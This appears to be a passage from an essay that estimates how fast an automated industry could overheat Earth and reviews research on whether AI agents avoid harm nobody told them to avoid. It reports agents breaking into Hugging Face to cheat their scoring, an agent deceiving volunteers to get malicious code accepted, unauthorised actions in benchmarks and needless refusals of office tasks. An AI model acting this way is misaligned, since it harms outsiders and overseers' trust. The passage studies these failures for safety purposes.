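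Collectors near Earth could do it with far less. If they sat directly between Earth and the sun, captured 5 percent of the sunlight on its way here and turned a quarter of it into electricity, they would supply about 2,200 terawatts. That is 110 times today's energy use, or nearly seven doublings. The data-centre satellites that companies now propose would mostly not shade Earth. Google plans to use an orbit that follows the line between day and night because satellites there get almost constant sunlight, and most of their shadows miss the planet. Musk wants to add 100 gigawatts of satellites each year, which would have about 300 square kilometres of panels. Even if they all flew directly in front of Earth, they would cover less than 1/400,000 of its disc.

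For these reasons, darkness is unlikely to be the first danger from an industry that starts on Earth, but it becomes a serious danger if the industry moves into space and keeps growing there.

### Using up the oxygen

The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Burning fossil fuels uses about 37 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, it would take about 16,000 years to halve the oxygen in the air, which would leave people at sea level with about as much as the residents of La Rinconada have now.

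At 300 times today's rate, burning fossil fuel would take about 54 years to remove that much oxygen, but the fuel would run out first. A generous estimate of all the fossil fuel that anyone could ever extract is about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, which would last less than two years at that rate. Burning it all would lower oxygen only from 20.9 to about 20.6 percent of the air, while the carbon dioxide caused severe warming. Burning every plant and all the organic matter in the soil as well would remove less than another 1 percent of the oxygen.

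Machines would have to rust about 1.4 million billion tonnes of iron to halve the oxygen in the air. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, mostly from ore that already contains oxygen, so when this steel rusts it mostly takes back the oxygen that smelting removed. The gradual loss of oxygen is therefore the least plausible environmental harm in Critch's production-web stories, though an AI-run industry might still poison the air.

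### Gases that trap more heat than carbon dioxide

Fluorinated gases are a more realistic danger because industry already releases them. Chip factories leak them, electrical equipment leaks sulphur hexafluoride, and aluminium smelters emit carbon tetrafluoride. Measurements of the air suggest that the world emits roughly 30,000 tonnes a year of fluorinated gases that last for centuries or longer. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls a "few hundred megatons" lethal. If that means 300 million tonnes, releasing it at today's rate would take 10,000 years.

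Releasing 300 million tonnes of a potent greenhouse gas may not be enough to kill everyone. Vermeer does not name a gas, so this estimate uses sulphur hexafluoride, which is among the most potent for its weight. That amount would raise its concentration by about 12 parts per billion, and each part per billion traps about 0.57 watts per square metre. The total, a little under 7 watts per square metre, would cause between 5 and 6 °C of warming under the IPCC's central feedback value. This would be a catastrophe for farming, but people could still live in the coolest regions. Warming of 10 °C would take about 550 million tonnes. Making everywhere uninhabitable, as Vermeer describes, would take considerably more unless the climate is much more sensitive than the IPCC's central estimate.

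RAND, as quoted by The Sociable, claims that nobody could release so much gas unintentionally. That holds for an economy of roughly today's size, but not for one thousands of times larger. If today's emissions doubled every year along with the rest of industry, they would add up to 300 million tonnes in a little over 13 years without anyone trying to warm the planet.

Waste heat would probably become lethal sooner in such an economy, though, and chip factories can destroy most of the gas before it escapes. The gases would become lethal first only if the industries that emit them grew much faster than energy use, which is possible if AI systems mainly build chips.

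### How fast an automated industry could grow

Balbi and Lingam report that energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year on average since the industrial revolution. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, put energy use at 12 terawatts in 1998, so growth has continued at about that pace since. At 2 percent a year, energy use doubles every 35 years and takes nearly 290 years to reach 300 times today's level, so people would have centuries to notice the problem.

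Davidson and Hadshar think that fully automated factories could at first double in number about once a year. American manufacturing each year produces goods worth about half the value of its buildings and machines, so if it made only more factories, it would double in about two years. They expect abundant AI labour to shorten this. They also start from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, which would pay for itself in five months. Accounting for the new factories needed raises the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human labour bring it back to about a year. These figures are rough, and one passage in their appendix gives the initial doubling time as "a few years".

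Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after output has doubled a few times, so they estimate that the growth rate of robots would double after every one to five doublings. They use living things as a guide to the eventual limit. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. At that pace, the waste heat of a whole economy could grow to 300 times today's level in about two months. But animals find their food ready-made, while robot factories have to mine ore, refine metal and make computer chips, which is a good reason to treat weekly doubling as an outer limit, as Davidson and Hadshar do.

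Damon Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed evidence: the American government's 2017 figures on what 402 industries buy from each other. He calculated how fast these industries could expand if machines did all the work. Output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If owners spent half of the output on other things, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

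For waste heat, his estimate for electricity is more useful than his estimate for output. Starting from today's economy, he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations are expensive and the world already has many of them. If all energy use followed this path and then doubled every one or two years, it would reach 300 times today's level after 12 to 18 years.

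*How fast could robot production scale up?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides a check on these figures. Production of most kinds of robot has been doubling about every three years. Production of humanoid robots is doubling every six months, but only about 16,000 were made in 2025. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid output to about 500,000 a year, which the industry would reach in two and a half years at its current growth rate, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. Rapid growth in such a small industry is weak evidence about how quickly mines and power stations could double.

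Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades, would doubt that automation could spread this quickly. Binder replies that slow adoption would delay explosive growth but not prevent it. He also argues that a ban on the robots would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed them would soon be much richer than the rest. His reply seems right about an economy that is already fully automated, but he assumes that such an economy is possible, so his figures can't be used to predict when, or whether, AI will be able to do all the work.

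The oceans would delay the warming too. If industry doubled every year, then for each degree of surface warming, the top 70 metres of the sea would absorb about 4.5 watts per square metre, averaged over the planet. Deeper water would absorb roughly 0.7 watts, and only 1.2 would escape to space. Ten degrees of warming would then require 64 watts per square metre instead of 12, which would take about two and a half more doublings. The delay would be shorter on land, where people live, because land warms faster than the sea.

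### Starting from today's data centres

An AI-run industry might begin as a small part of the economy. In 2025 the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity, an average of 55 gigawatts, or less than 0.3 percent of the energy people use. Their electricity use would have to double about eight and a half times to equal humanity's energy use today, and then double about eight more times to warm the planet by 10 °C.

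The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which implies growth of about 17 percent in a year. If that growth rate somehow continued, their electricity use would take more than 70 years to reach the lethal level. If it doubled every year, it would take 17 years.

If growth sped up in the way Davidson and Hadshar describe, an industry's starting size would have little effect on when it reached the lethal level. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. An industry that started with all of today's energy use would reach that level in about five years. One that started with only the energy use of today's data centres would take less than a year longer, because its later doublings would be so short.

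### Which limit comes first

The table compares the routes at two rates of growth, starting from today's total industry. The years given for waste heat do not include the delay caused by the oceans.

| Route | What it would take | If industry doubles every year | If industry grows by 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide damages farming | Burning all known fossil fuel reserves | 6 to 7 years | About 50 years |
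| Solar panels replace farms | 55 to 150 times today's energy use | 6 to 7 years | 210 to 250 years |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 10 °C | 300 times today's energy use from fusion or other non-solar sources | 8 years | 290 years |
| Fluorinated gases reach RAND's quantity | 300 million tonnes in total | 13 years | 270 years |
| The oceans boil away within a decade | 600,000 times today's energy use | 19 years | 670 years |
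| Collectors around the sun block 5 percent of its light | A trillion times today's energy use | 40 years | 1,400 years |
| Oxygen in the air falls by half | More fuel than Earth has | Not by burning | Not by burning |

Farming fails in the earliest cases, which fits the evidence that food is more fragile than the human body. These cases could cause mass death within the first seven doublings, while many people could still survive outdoors. Waste heat is the first route on the list that would also make most inhabited places too hot for an unprotected body. It would threaten every refuge only after more growth.

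The order depends heavily on the source of energy. Without fusion or advanced fission, an industry could not produce lethal waste heat from fuels on Earth, and a solar-powered industry would run short of land first. Beaming energy down from collectors in space would heat Earth about as much as fusion, so an industry that expanded into space but kept its factories on Earth could still overheat the planet.

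Economists often raise a different objection to such limits, which is that better technology and substitutes will relax them. Malani, in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, describes their long dispute with natural scientists, who point to finite resources. The economists' point matters here because heat limits how much energy an industry can use, not the value of what it produces. If computers became a thousand times more efficient, an AI could do a thousand times as much thinking with the same heat. But greater efficiency protects people only if the AI stops when it has done enough, because an AI that always had a use for more computing would run more computers.

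Uncertainty about the climate matters less than uncertainty about growth. If industry doubles every year, the date of lethal warming varies by about two years across the IPCC's range for the feedback value. Growth at today's rate would delay that date by nearly three centuries.

Serving people would take far less energy than the lethal amount. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, its waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.3 °C. At 30 times today's use, the warming would be about 1 °C, provided the energy came from sources that don't emit carbon dioxide. An industry would have to grow roughly another tenfold before its heat became deadly to most people.

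## Whether AI systems avoid harm that nobody told them to avoid

An industry capable of overheating the planet might not do so if the AI systems running it took care not to harm people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to be indifferent to people, while Christiano thinks it could quite possibly care slightly about them. Since 2016, researchers have studied a small version of the question of whether AI systems avoid harm that nobody told them to avoid, first with simulated robots and more recently with systems that handle email and write software.

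### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. Its designers could penalize it for breaking the vase, but it might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later made this problem precise in their theorem about incomplete scores.

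Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general way to prevent harmful side effects, since painting robots, cleaning robots and factory controllers should all avoid knocking over furniture. One idea was to penalise a robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then also try to stop people from changing them. Another was to penalise the robot's influence, using a standard measure of how many different outcomes it can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes adds little influence, because the robot can only press it or not. The robot might even break a vase on purpose to remove the option of breaking it later.

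### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed measuring damage by what an action makes impossible. Once the vase breaks, the robot can no longer bring about any state of the room in which the vase is whole. Their measure is

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the state of the world after the robot acts, and *s*′ is the baseline, meaning the state if the robot had done nothing. The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the robot can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't, so *d* is the share of all possible states that the action puts out of reach. The robot's score is its reward for the task minus *β* times *d*, where *β* is a weight the designers choose.

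Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot and its box can be in ten positions and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes 20 possible states. The robot can reach all 20 while the vase is whole but only ten once it is broken, so breaking it gives a *d* of 10/20, or 0.5. Going round the vase keeps all 20 within reach, so *d* is 0. Delivering the box earns 10 points, and each step loses 1.

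| Route | Steps | Score without the penalty | *d* | Score with *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Round the vase | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The penalty makes the longer route better, although nobody told the robot about vases.

Some tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which involves breaking eggs. If the robot earns 20 points for the omelette and loses 5 for breaking the eggs, it still makes the omelette because the reward outweighs the penalty. But the formula doesn't distinguish eggs from vases, so a large enough reward would make the robot break the vase too.

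This is a serious weakness when the possible damage is great. With two vases in the room there are 40 states. Breaking the first puts half of them out of reach, and breaking the second removes another quarter. Breaking ten vases in a room of ten would remove 99.9 percent. If nothing else in the room changes, the fractions lost can't add up to more than 1, so the total penalty can't exceed *β*, however much the robot destroys. An industry whose reward kept growing with its output would eventually gain more from destruction than it lost to any fixed penalty.

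The baseline that the robot compares the world with also matters. In one of the team's tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. A robot that used the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi can't be undone. In another test, the robot earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the robot had never acted, it saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both mistakes. With this baseline, relative reachability also passed a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which the robot has to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. All these tests used gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares.

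### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measured how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. A robot that breaks a vase becomes worse at every goal involving the vase, so even randomly chosen goals can reveal the damage. The experiments normally used 30 random goals, but five were enough.

The full version of this method, attainable utility preservation, avoided every side effect in five gridworlds, while relative reachability failed in two. One of the five tested whether the agent would disable its own off switch. The method discourages this because it penalises gains in ability as well as losses, and an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the same baseline and penalised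 gains.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test than gridworlds, which have only dozens of states. The test is a video game with billions of states, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The paper warned that both methods needed more research before use in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the attainable utility preservation penalty in the game. They rewarded an agent for adding or removing cells of one colour and measured how much it disturbed green patterns that the reward ignored. Across four tasks, it did between 28 and 75 percent as much damage as an agent without the penalty, usually while earning a similar reward.

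That is a substantial improvement, but the agent still did a lot of damage, and the team tested it in the environments where it had trained. Damage tended to rise when training covered more environments. When the penalty was too high, the agent stopped moving altogether. Turner and colleagues advised developers not to rely blindly even on a well-tested penalty.

### From a room to a planet

Krakovna and colleagues write that the exact form of relative reachability is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, because it compares every pair of states. Attainable utility preservation needs less computation, but its success in a video game is only weak evidence that it would work in an economy.

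More computing power would not solve the problem of choosing a baseline against which to measure an AI's side effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee, because the car would have crashed and spilled it anyway. Similarly, if people would starve without an AI running the world's farms, famine would be part of the baseline, and the AI would get no penalty for causing one.

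Damage from many sources is also hard to penalise. Suppose 10,000 AI-run factories together overheat the planet, and each AI is penalised for the difference between the actual world and the world as it would be if its own factory had stood idle. Every penalty could be close to zero, because the other 9,999 factories would have overheated the planet anyway. Such a penalty would therefore do little about Critch's production web unless it applied to all the firms together.

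Many effects on the habitat take decades to appear, but the planning agents in the 2019 experiments looked only nine steps ahead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust the weight of these penalties while a system runs, with a mathematical guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This could help with mistakes that people can survive and count, but it offers much less protection against a disaster that people could not survive even once.

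### What language models changed

The 2016 robot needed a penalty partly because it had no information about what a vase was or why anyone would want one. Language models learn from human writing and can explain that people need air, water and food. It is still unclear whether this knowledge guides their actions, especially when acting on it would get in the way of finishing a task.

Developers can now also describe good behaviour in ordinary language instead of a formula. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them to minimise unexpected side effects, especially on third parties, and to consider asking before they act. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to weigh harm to third parties and to society, and to be especially careful about destructive actions when working without supervision. It also says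 that reporting that a task is impossible is much better than getting round a safeguard.

These rules are close to the general instruction that Amodei and colleagues wanted, and they cover harms that nobody has listed. They are good evidence of what the two companies intend, but only tests can show how closely the models follow them.

In ManagerBench (2025), Adi Simhi and colleagues tested whether language models avoid harm they can recognise. They gave each model the role of a manager choosing between an option that achieves a business goal but harms people and a safer option that achieves less. Many models often chose the harmful option. When asked how harmful the options were, the models largely agreed with people, so they had recognised the harm but given the goal priority. In a second set of cases, the harm fell only on objects, and some of the more careful models gave up the goal needlessly.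 The choices were written scenarios, and a model may act differently when it controls real equipment.

### Tests of unrequested damage

In more recent tests, researchers give AI agents, meaning language models that can use software tools, ordinary office work and record what else the agents do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each contained a trap, such as an ambiguous request or an opportunity to do more than the user had asked. Across 11 leading models, 15.2 percent of runs included an unauthorised action, such as changing the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent included such an action.

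*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that write and run code, uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening security settings. A user who sees that the task is finished may not look for the damage.

Much of the damage in the office tests seems to come from misunderstanding. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous but averaged 8.4 percent with the other traps. An agent that updates the wrong Tuesday meeting has probably made a mistake rather than shown indifference to the people attending. Better models might make fewer such mistakes without caring more about the people affected.

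Agents can also be too cautious. *ClawsBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs of office tasks after a warning that authentication was disabled, but carried on normally when it saw the same warning in different agent software. Other agents sent confidential financial information outside the company. Some removed the budget figures first but still sent the email to people who should not have received it. These systems do show caution, but not reliably, and it can depend on details unrelated to how much harm is at stake.

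All of these office tests mainly check whether an agent did something its user had not authorised, which limits what they can show about harm to the habitat. An AI that overheated the planet might have permission for every power station it built. The harm would come from all the stations together, and the people harmed might not be the AI's users.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, investigated the attack with help from a researcher at Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were supposed to work alone on computer-security exercises, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to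 learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could cheat.

The agents broke into Hugging Face as a means to their goal, not out of hostility. The break-in was therefore not strictly a side effect, but it shows how much weight they gave to an outsider's interests. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the other agents. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to get information for the group, so they could give up their own goals for others, but hardly any did so for the company they were attacking.

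The circumstances were unusual. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and many had exercises they could not complete by the permitted method. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had sometimes rewarded cooperation with other agents. METR relied heavily on AI to read the records, because there were far too many for people to read, and warns that this may have introduced errors.

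The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own exercises that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several identities to try to persuade volunteers to accept malicious code into a public software project. A volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

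Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people. AISI says it had been unclear whether models trained to behave well needed such an instruction, and this one evidently did. Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but others behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI had switched off some of the usual safety filters, and it can't yet say whether the agent understood that its targets were real.

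### Two ways to read the failures

The evidence can support the view that AI systems put their task ahead of other people's interests when the two conflict. The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were doing wrong, so better knowledge would not have stopped them. Developers train agents to be persistent, and that persistence also made these agents search for ways around every obstacle. If a similar system ran the world's power stations, it might keep building more even after correctly predicting that the heat would kill people.

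The same evidence can support a more reassuring view. AISI found no such behaviour in 112 of its 122 runs, and most of the 19 unauthorised actions it counted came from one agent's sustained effort. People noticed the problems and could change the systems responsible. None of these agents had nearly enough power to alter a planet. An agent willing to break into a company's computers might also refuse to kill anyone, just as many people who would cheat in an exam would never commit murder.

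The evidence better supports the first view of what current agents do under pressure. They show some concern for outsiders, rather than the complete indifference that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, but it is too weak or unreliable to depend on. The second view is right that the incidents provide little evidence about extreme harm, but that lack of evidence is no reason to assume that agents would refuse to cause it. The second view is also less reassuring about a prepotent AI, because people could no longer correct the AI.

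The incidents are a poor test of Christiano's claim that even slight kindness could save people. An agent given an impossible exercise could pass only by cheating, so restraint would have meant failing. In Christiano's scenario, restraint would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Researchers could test the claim by giving agents a harmful method and a slower, harmless one, then varying the delay. The claim would look much weaker if agents still chose the harmful method to save only a second, and stronger if they stopped harming others as soon as the delay became small. Even then, impatience and rivalry could still make restraint a large sacrifice.

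Varying the severity of the harm would be just as informative. An agent might delete a stranger's file to finish a task but refuse to poison a simulated town's water. The comparison with cheating in an exam would be a good one if agents chose harmful methods much less often as the harm became more severe, but not if their choices depended only on how badly they needed those methods. The agents would have to believe that the situation was real, which is difficult to arrange safely and to confirm afterwards.

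It also matters why the behaviour arises and whether corrections last. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. A good test of a fix would use harms that were absent from the training. Suppose a developer trains agents not to delete files or deceive volunteers. If the agents then also avoided draining a simulated lake, they would have learned something general about other people's interests. If they drained it, the developer would still have to specify each harm separately.

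Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 runs on average has about a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Researchers would therefore need about 3,000 runs with no failures to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. Even a low rate would be reassuring only if the failures were unrelated. Different mistakes at a thousand factories may do little lasting damage to the planet, but if all the factories ignore their waste heat, the combined heat will warm it.

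The most relevant experiment would put AI agents in charge of a simulated industry for many simulated years. Their instructions would cover only output, every action would be within their authority, and pollution would build up too slowly for any single decision to look dangerous. Researchers could see whether the agents noticed the harm to people and whether they slowed down or asked for guidance. They could also test whether the agents still responded this way when competing with agents that did not.
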